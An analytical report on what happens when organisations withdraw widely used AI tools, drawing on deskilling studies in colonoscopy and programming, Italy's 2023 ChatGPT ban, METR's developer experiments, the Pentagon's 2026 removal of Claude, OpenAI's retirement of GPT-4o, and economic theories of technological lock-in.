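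Critics have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they find.

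Another result suggests that something besides lost skill affected detection. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that doctors in the same study found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies when the AI was on. If the software helped and nothing else had changed, that figure should have been above 28.4%. Heavier workloads or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Or the doctors may have become less watchful in both cases, with the software offsetting only part of the decline.

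In a letter about Budzyń and colleagues' study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may search less intently for growths when software finds them reliably, and give more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They don't consider this harmful unless the software fails or becomes unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

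### Doctors who lost the AI altogether

The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, so they had not gone through a withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway who each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Together the doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

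| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again | Benefit of AI (points) | Skill lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 veterans | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | −3.1 | 6.0 |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 7.6 | −4.4 |

On these unadjusted figures, the less experienced Norwegians were the only group that found more with AI, and they kept some of that gain after the AI was removed. But most of the remaining gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Neither Norwegian group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced.

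This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice in the third phase than in the first, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did too few colonoscopies in that phase to tell much about whether their skill had changed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

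Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the effect it found might fade some time after the AI is removed. If they are right, a hospital that withdraws this software should expect its worst results in the first weeks. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years and found no decline in unaided detection. The researchers included developers of the software. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

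### People who learned the work with AI

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI. But someone who learns a job with AI may never learn to do it unaided. In that case, U₀ doesn't exist, and the employer has no earlier level of unaided performance to return to.

A 2026 Anthropic study by Shen and Tamkin tested this with professional software engineers learning an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, engineers who had AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations, so the typical engineer who learned without AI did better than about 77% of those who learned with it.

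*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found the opposite among students. One study session without AI raised their test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students who had studied with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores.

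How people use AI could explain much of this conflict. Shen and Tamkin found from screen recordings that engineers who handed the work over to the AI tended to do poorly on the quiz, while those who stayed engaged with the material kept more of what they learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that the students who gained most had asked for explanations of concepts, whereas those who had the AI write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved performance at the time but lowered it afterwards, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

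However, the participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. People who found the puzzles hard probably asked for help more often, so the group that asked might have been slower anyway.

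*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Programmers whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those linked to teams for elite contests. Again, AI use was not randomly assigned.

Two colleagues who produce the same output with an AI tool may differ greatly in how well they would cope without it. An employer could check this by giving both a typical task to do without AI. Years of experience with the tool would be a poor guide, since one colleague may have spent them learning from the AI and the other letting it do the work.

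### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access four weeks later. Economists used the ban to study developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Three papers compared Italians with developers in nearby countries, and each reached a different conclusion.

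| Paper | Developers | Part of the ban studied | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | First two working days, then the next three | Whether a developer published a release that day | About 50% less likely for two days, then back to normal |
| 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | First four working days | Whether a developer did productive work that day, and whether projects accepted it | No overall change, but more and better work from less experienced developers |
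| 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | All four weeks | Number of contributions each week | Down 6.4% overall and 15.2% among novices |

The 50% figure comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) and refers to releases, which are versions of a program that are ready for other people to use. Developers normally had a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day. The ban cut that by about 1.2 percentage points, and only among developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, so the result does not mean that Italian programmers did half as much work.

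Italians also searched more for software that disguises a user's location, and used it more. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers lost time getting round the ban, which would explain why they recovered so quickly. These workarounds are also a clear example of users quietly resisting a withdrawal.

The same economists replaced this paper with Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. Without ChatGPT, developers with accounts opened in 2017 or later became about two percentage points more likely to do productive work on a given day, from a usual 23%, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed. More experienced developers were largely unaffected, though they resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Beginners may have done better because ChatGPT had distracted them or because it made many mistakes at the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky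 cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, counted developers' new projects, code changes and proposed changes in the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. Novices, the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, made 15.2% fewer of these contributions during the ban, while other groups showed no significant change. Bonabi and colleagues say novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. But they also report that no group then differed significantly from its level before the ban, so the evidence for lasting harm is weak.

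Bonabi and colleagues estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week alone, the same week in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. So the results probably don't differ only because the harm took longer than four days to appear. The papers also use different measures. A developer who made eight changes in a day instead of ten would count as equally active in the 2024 paper and 20% less productive in the 2025 one. But Kreitmeir and Raschky say their results were similar when they counted actions, so the difference in measures probably isn't the whole explanation either.

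The papers also define inexperience differently. Someone who joined GitHub in 2018 counts as less experienced in the 2024 paper but probably belongs to the middle group in the 2025 one. The papers use different comparison countries too. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were available to Italians, while Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had reached Europe.

The ban is therefore poor evidence about whether losing ChatGPT harmed novices. It is even weaker evidence about lost skill, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months and few developers could have forgotten how to program in that time. An employer that withdraws AI now would also be taking a far more capable tool from people who have had years to get used to it.

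### Four days without language models

The diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* followed ten frequent users of language models, recruited in South Korea, as they gave up the models for four working days. Six were students. The participants wrote in a diary whenever they wanted to use a language model and were interviewed afterward.

Several participants put tasks off until the four days without AI were over, or dropped them. Some accepted lower standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT revise her English messages to her professor, decided that they didn't need to be perfect. Participants also underestimated how long their work would take, which suggests they hadn't realised how much the AI had been speeding it up.

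But participants also understood their work better without AI, because they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and they felt more ownership of what they produced. They had been reluctant to bother colleagues with questions, yet two found people more helpful than AI. Someone who objects to losing an AI tool may not expect these benefits.

All ten said that using language models had held back their skills. The researchers think the disruption shows that people had arranged their work around instant help, not that they had lost skills. Both could be true, and four days is too short to tell. If the difficulty came mostly from routines, it should ease within a few weeks as people find new ones, but people who had never learned a skill would need training.

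The participants were also volunteers who knew the AI would come back. One undergraduate said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study therefore did not cover the work she would have found hardest.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the same problem on a larger scale (METR, 2026). In early 2025, it had tested experienced open-source developers by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval, 2% to 39% longer), though they believed it had made them faster.

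METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and over 800 tasks. This time more developers declined to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

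An experiment can make AI look less useful than it is if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has five tasks that would each take 20 hours unaided, and AI cuts two of them to 2 hours each but makes no difference to the other three. AI saves her 36 hours out of 100. If she keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, the results will show no time saved.

The results may therefore understate the benefit. Developers from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new participants took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR calls these data very weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it concluded in February 2026, partly from talking to participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up, and by more than in early 2025.

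The refusals are harder to interpret because METR paid $150 an hour in the first experiment and $50 in the second. A developer who wants $60 an hour for her time and another $40 to work without AI would accept $150 and refuse $50, even if her opinion of AI had not changed. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but that the pay cut probably contributed.

Even a refusal that had nothing to do with pay would be weak evidence that AI made someone more productive. If the developers in early 2025 had said that losing AI would slow them down, they would have been sincere but, on average, wrong. They may have valued AI because it made the work more pleasant or less tiring, which is a real benefit but not the same as speed. Later developers' reluctance to work without AI looks better founded, because AI had improved and METR's estimates by then pointed towards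 a gain.

METR could separate these motives by randomly offering some developers $50 an hour and others $150 for the same tasks without AI. The difference in refusal rates would show how much the pay cut mattered. METR would still have to time developers' work with and without AI to learn whether those who held out for more money were right about what they would lose.

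## What happened when widely used AI was taken away in 2025 and 2026?

METR's developers could turn down tasks that they would have had to do without AI. Pentagon staff had no such choice when the US government ordered them to give up Claude in 2026, though some stalled. The removal took a little over seven months. ChatGPT users had more influence, at least at first. In August 2025, OpenAI restored an older model, GPT-4o, within days of withdrawing it, but retired it six months later.

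### Why the Pentagon stopped using Claude

Anthropic announced a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model the military approved for its classified networks. According to Air Force Times, staff used it to search large datasets and write software. It also ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets.

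During months of talks, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which can fire without a person approving each shot. The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon held that the military and the law, not a private supplier, should decide how it used the model.

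The Pentagon also worried about relying on a single company. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, describes how this began. After the US raid on Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael feared that Claude might refuse to work during the next operation. He told Hegseth that the department had no alternative if that happened.

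The talks failed, and on February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon got six months because its military systems already depended on Claude. Hegseth said the same day that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to companies linked to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon formally notified the company in early March, according to Fortune (2026).

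Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then sent commanders a memo about removing Claude from important systems. CBS News reports that these included systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued. Because Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, two courts heard its objections, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company.

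On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority said the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that the law does not count a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Anthropic petitioned against the ruling on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

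Neither court ordered the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Even Lin's order left it free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

### How six months became seven

The Pentagon's original deadline was August 27. Davies's March memo allowed 180 days from its date, and in April she restarted that period with a nearly identical memo, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

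| Date of the order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Six months | August 27 |
| March 6 | 180 days | September 2 |
| April 2 | 180 days | September 29 |

The April memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Dropping those words may have protected the removal from the lawsuit, because a department can change suppliers without calling the old one dangerous. The extension also rewarded delay, since a unit that had done nothing in March was no worse off in April and had some reason to expect the deadline to move again.

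Units could also ask to keep Claude for longer. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the March memo allowed exemptions for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists". The unit had to submit a plan for managing the risk, and only Davies could approve it. It's harder to claim that a tool is irreplaceable in a document that a senior official will check than in a comment to a reporter, so the number of applications would be better evidence than anonymous complaints of how many units really couldn't manage without Claude.

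On March 17, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products that the military was using in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

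If the move began in mid-April, the Pentagon had shifted 90% of the work in about 21 weeks. At that pace, the last 10% would take a little over two weeks, so Michael's forecast was reasonable if the remaining systems were no harder to move than the others. The Pentagon seems to have finished slightly late. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, an article by 吳 (2026) for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that the Pentagon said in October that it had completely stopped using Anthropic's products.

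### Had Claude already left Maven?

Officials and anonymous sources gave different accounts of the most important system. In September, Michael said that Palantir's work, including all of Maven, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran.

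The two accounts may be compatible. 吳, who summarises the BBC's report, says the military used Claude to sort satellite and drone images and help identify possible targets. That sounds like Maven's work, but 吳 does not name the system. The sources could have been describing part of the 10% that Michael said had not yet moved.

Michael and the BBC's sources may also have meant different things by "moving". An organisation can send most of its work to a new model and keep the old one running for tasks the new one handles badly, as the Pentagon did with its travel systems. An official who counts systems with a working replacement will report a higher figure than one who counts only systems where nobody can use Claude any more, which is the count that fits the definition of decommissioning.

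Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the removal as quick and easy. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and anyone who opposed the order had reason to stress how much the military still needed Claude. Records of how many requests Maven sent to Claude each week would settle the question.

### Why some staff delayed

The people who spoke to Reuters in March, for a story carried by Air Force Times, described four obstacles, not all of which amount to resistance.

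Security officials must approve a replacement before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, said approval could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The whole removal took about half that time. The Pentagon may have hurried the approvals, or his estimate may have been too high for this kind of change.

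A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing the model itself was simple. But software changes at the Pentagon are slow even when nobody objects. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months." An official who disliked Claude would have faced the same wait for approval, so this part of the delay is a switching cost and is not evidence of how staff felt.

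Maven relied on many prompts and workflows (automated sequences of tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model. Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows.

Building something new with a tool that is about to disappear may look irrational, but it depends on what they were building. A program that Claude has written will keep running after Claude is gone. A workflow that sends every request to Claude will stop, but it may still repay the effort. Suppose one takes 10 hours to build and saves two hours a week. With 26 weeks left, it saves

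26 × 2 − 10 = 42 hours.

With four weeks left, it loses two hours. Staff therefore had a decent case for continuing in March if no approved replacement was ready, but hardly any by late August. This calculation leaves out the Pentagon's reason for removing Claude. If the model might really fail during an operation, every new workflow that depended on it increased the possible harm.

One IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said that Grok, xAI's rival model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said some staff had gone back to programs such as Excel to do by hand what Claude had done for them. They had lost a useful tool, at least until a replacement arrived.

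Michael said the opposite in September, that people using Maven much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and that Grok was far faster than both. Staff who preferred Claude in March could have changed their minds by then, because the competing models had improved. But Michael is a weak witness on this, and so is a contractor who has spent months building with Claude. The Pentagon could have learned more by having staff compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

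Another official told Vincent about paying for Claude privately and doing in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. However, the complaint was mainly about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox. Adding Claude to that platform with the same limits might not have helped much. People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them, as METR's first group of developers did.

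A chief information officer at one federal agency planned to remove Claude slowly, expecting the government and Anthropic to reach an agreement before the order's six months ended. Contractors faced a similar choice: they could move quickly to another supplier, or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

Such a bet can be sensible even for someone with no attachment to Claude. Suppose a unit needs 1,000 hours to rebuild its workflows if it starts now, or 1,300 if it waits and has to rush. If p is the chance that the government cancels the order in time, waiting costs an average of

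(1 − p) × 1,300 hours.

This is less than 1,000 hours if p is above about 23%. In March, a value that high might have seemed a fair guess. Michael had said the talks were dead, but Anthropic's chief executive was reportedly trying to revive them, and the company had promised to sue.

The lawsuit was a weaker reason to wait than the talks were. Anthropic had said that choosing contractors was the Pentagon's prerogative, so even a complete victory in court would have left the department free to drop Claude. People who delayed because of the lawsuit guessed wrong, although the extra month made their mistake less harmful.

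### Sunk costs, careers and identity at the Pentagon

The Pentagon case offers strong evidence of switching costs and some evidence that Claude was more useful than its early replacements. It offers much less evidence for the other three explanations.

One contractor said the department's career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI." This is the closest example of a sunk cost in these reports. The staff may have resented the wasted effort, but they may also have expected to repeat it, which would be a future cost. No one in these reports argued for keeping Claude because of the $200 million contract.

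Career concerns mostly helped the Pentagon withdraw Claude, because staff who refused to give it up would have put their careers at risk. Few would have owed their rank to Claude in particular.

Developers may have been proud of the agents they stood to lose, but the agents were also useful, and nobody quoted in the reports described the loss in terms of their own identity. Someone who saw herself as good with AI could continue to do so with another model. The Pentagon was withdrawing one company's product while encouraging staff to use AI more, and one official told team members not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once. The case is therefore little evidence of how people would react if the Pentagon took AI away altogether.

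Some problems would also have appeared only after people had switched. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for the mistakes Claude used to make while the new model made different ones. Suppose Claude makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers and experienced users catch 90% of them, so they miss two. A better model makes 15 errors, but people who don't know its weaknesses catch 70%, so they miss four or five. Their work would be less accurate for a time even though the new model was better. Michael's 90% figure counted systems moved, so it didn't measure this loss of accuracy.

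### Why ChatGPT users fought for GPT-4o

OpenAI's customers could protest in public without putting their jobs at risk. On August 7, 2025, the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

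Huiqian Lai (2026), in *"Please, Don't Kill the Only Model That Still Feels Human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the August protest and found two main sources of resistance. Some people depended on GPT-4o because they had built it into their work. Others were attached to it as a companion with its own character and felt that GPT-5 could not replace it.

Dependence at work fits two of the explanations from the Pentagon case, usefulness and switching costs. A writer who has spent months learning how to get the right tone from GPT-4o has to start again with GPT-5, and she may never get quite the same results. It is hard to tell from the posts whether usefulness or switching costs matter more to her.

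Attachment to a companion doesn't fit any of the five reasons well. The closest is the plain loss of something useful, if comfort and company count as uses. A more capable model would not make up for that loss, because the user valued how GPT-4o talked to her. Occupational identity doesn't apply, since she need not use GPT-4o for work or think of herself as a member of any group. The hours she has spent talking to it are a sunk cost, but she may miss the conversations themselves, as people miss a friend without regretting the time they spent.

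Lai also found that once users felt the way OpenAI withdrew the model had taken away their choice, individual complaints turned into a shared protest about their rights. This matches Kanter's view that people dislike having a change imposed on them. But Lai's evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because the angriest users may have been the most likely to write about both choice and rights.

Usage of GPT-4o after OpenAI restored it gives some further support to the idea that choice mattered. If 0.1% of users chose the model each day, some who had demanded its return may have wanted the option more than the model, or tried GPT-5 for a few months and found that they liked it. But the figure probably understates how many people would have been happy to keep GPT-4o, because it was available only to paying customers, who had to select it themselves. OpenAI also had an interest in making the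 group sound small.

A sample of protesters can show why people protested, but not how common their feelings were. Suppose 1% of a million users object to losing a model and some of them post about it. Lai's method would yield the same reasons whether the other 990,000 were happy with the change or had not noticed it. The method may also give too much weight to attachment, because someone who loses a companion may want to post about it publicly, while someone whose spreadsheet has stopped working is more likely to contact customer support.

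### Withdrawals that caused little trouble

The Pentagon and GPT-4o cases are well known partly because people objected, so they make resistance look more common than it is. Suppose organisations withdraw 100 AI tools in a year and staff resist five of the withdrawals. If reporters cover four of those five and four of the other 95, half of the published stories will be about resistance, although it occurred in one case in 20.

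The order that caused delays inside the Pentagon met less resistance at some of its suppliers. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within about a week, ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were already replacing it. Alexander Harstrick, a managing partner at the firm, said that most of its companies had large defence contracts and interpreted the requirements strictly.

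These companies risked losing their main customer if they kept Claude, so they had a financial reason to withdraw it. They could also keep using it for other work, at least at first. Staff may have complained, but Harstrick spoke for an investor and might not have heard them. On this evidence, a strong enough commercial reason can outweigh any attachment employees have, just as fear for their careers led some Pentagon staff to comply.

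Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied a broader set of 40 cases in which organisations stopped designing, developing or using an algorithm because of the harm it did or might do. The cases tended to pass through the same six stages. People discover the algorithm, work out what is wrong with it and spread the word. They then argue with the organisation that controls it, which decides what to do and may finally shut the algorithm down.

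In those cases the pressure came mainly from people who wanted the algorithm gone. Someone it wrongly flags for fraud has invested no skill in it and has no reason to miss it. The organisation may still want to keep it, because it saves money or dropping it would look like an admission of fault. The conflict over Claude was different, because many of the users wanted to keep the tool and their superiors wanted it removed.

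Even these 40 cases are not a representative sample of withdrawals, because researchers could find only cases where somebody had made the harm public. An organisation that drops a little-used program may leave no record beyond a cancelled invoice. The University of Michigan's sepsis alerts might have disappeared the same way if researchers there had not been studying how well the model worked.

An organisation with many AI tools could measure the true rate from its own records. It would list every tool it had withdrawn in the past two years and count the complaints, requests for exemption and missed deadlines for each. It would also need to record how many people had used each tool every day, because we can't learn how people react to losing a tool they rely on by studying the withdrawal of one that had no regular users.

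## What do these cases predict for pulling back widely used AI?

The more people use an AI tool, the more anyone can learn about its harms, and the harder it becomes to take away. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government could easily change or stop a technology, but it doesn't know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time it does, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

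Collingridge called a technology entrenched once so much depends on it that it is hard to change. He thought societies could reduce the problem by keeping several options open and preferring technologies that are easy to correct. Long lead times, large units and heavy capital spending make mistakes harder to undo. By these standards, a chat subscription is easy to give up because the customer can cancel it, but the data centres behind it are large, costly investments of the kind he warned about.

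*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues from experience that technologies can sometimes be controlled in time, contrary to the most extreme reading of the dilemma. Rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up, and they have made flying very safe. But regulators cut car emissions without taking cars away, so their success is little evidence that widely used AI can be withdrawn. They also knew which pollutants to measure. The article finds risks harder to manage when they come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which seems a fair description of general-purpose AI.

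Collingridge was also not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. This weakness makes the dilemma hard to test, since anyone can say after a failed attempt at control that it came too late.

### How early users can lock a technology in

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) shows how a technology can become hard to leave without anyone planning it. He imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them happen to keep left, the rest do better by joining them, whether or not left is the better side. Paying a few drivers to keep right would then achieve little.

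In his model, people arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable with every person who has already chosen it. Suppose that a person's favourite is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 6, plus 1 for each earlier user. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if

6 + users of A > 10 + users of B,

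which happens once A is five users ahead. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. When A is 100 users ahead, a government would have to pay the next person who prefers B more than 96 to choose it. At the start, a few small payments could have tipped the whole market. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

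AI at work probably has increasing returns of this kind. Each new user makes it more worthwhile to write a guide or build an add-on, and gives colleagues another person to ask. As employers drop the old way of doing a task, fewer people remember how to do it that way.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis object that a technology can be expensive to leave without being a mistake. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people knew of a feasible option that was worth its cost and still didn't take it. They doubt this happens often, because people who would gain from switching have a reason to organise it.

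The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David repeated a claim that typists who retrained on a rival layout recovered the cost within ten days of starting. If that were true, keeping QWERTY would be an obvious waste, but Liebowitz and Margolis consider the case highly problematic. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, where he accepts that a market can depend on its history without failing.

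Their criticism is weaker when a withdrawal is meant to protect other people. Firms can arrange a switch among themselves when it would save them money, but they may gain nothing by giving up AI that endangers outsiders. Lock-in can therefore persist even if everyone knows about the danger.

### How deeply is AI embedded in work?

Nearly half of American workers use AI in their jobs, though for only a small part of the day. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports survey estimates for May 2026. Some 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work, up from 40.7% six months earlier. It accounted for 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them. If only users saved time, and they work average hours, each saved about

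2.2% / 0.452 = 4.9%,

or roughly two hours in a 40-hour week, provided that people judge their savings better than METR's first group of developers did.

Many people use AI only occasionally. In a study involving the pollster Gallup, cited by Chalfant (2026) in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do.

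Spending is far more concentrated than use. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, analyses payments by customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. In October 2026, 56.8% of these businesses paid for AI. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month, and the median among the top 1% was about $10,200. That 1% provides 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer service teams for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Ramp's customers lean towards technology companies, so AI is probably less common in American business as a whole.

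Executives describe much deeper dependence. In a survey of 542 US executives and decision-makers at organisations that pay for AI, only 6% said they could lose their main AI vendor the next day without interruption (Flanigan, 2026, *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*). Another 47% expected at least one key business function to stop working properly, and 27% relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. In IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026), 81% of 1,000 senior executives said a seven-day outage at a vendor would cause severe or critical disruption.

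Zapier, which employs Flanigan, and IBM both sell products meant to reduce such dependence. Many of the answers must also be guesses, since 91% of the executives in IBM's survey said they didn't fully understand their organisation's AI dependencies. But the executives could be right even though AI accounts for only 6.3% of working hours. A program that answers customers' emails overnight uses no one's working hours, but removing it could still stop a department from functioning.

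### Quick to learn, slow to rebuild

Most people can start using a chat model within minutes, unlike a tank or an attack aircraft, and many already use rival models. Among 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% used at least two models and 52.9% used three or more. Someone who already uses three models has little to learn if one is withdrawn.

Replacing a model inside an automated workflow or an agent takes much longer. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a working application while keeping the rest of it. The change took almost no effort for 13% of those companies, but 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% that needed more than a month.

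In 45% of cases, performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or it went back to the old model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer at the software company Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to one model and then find that the next one behaves differently. An organisation that has to withdraw a model can't go back to it, so it needs more testing time than these companies did.

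An organisation may not realise in advance how hard it will be to withdraw an AI tool. In Flanigan's survey, 89% of respondents thought they could change AI vendors within four weeks, but only 42% of those who had tried found it smooth.

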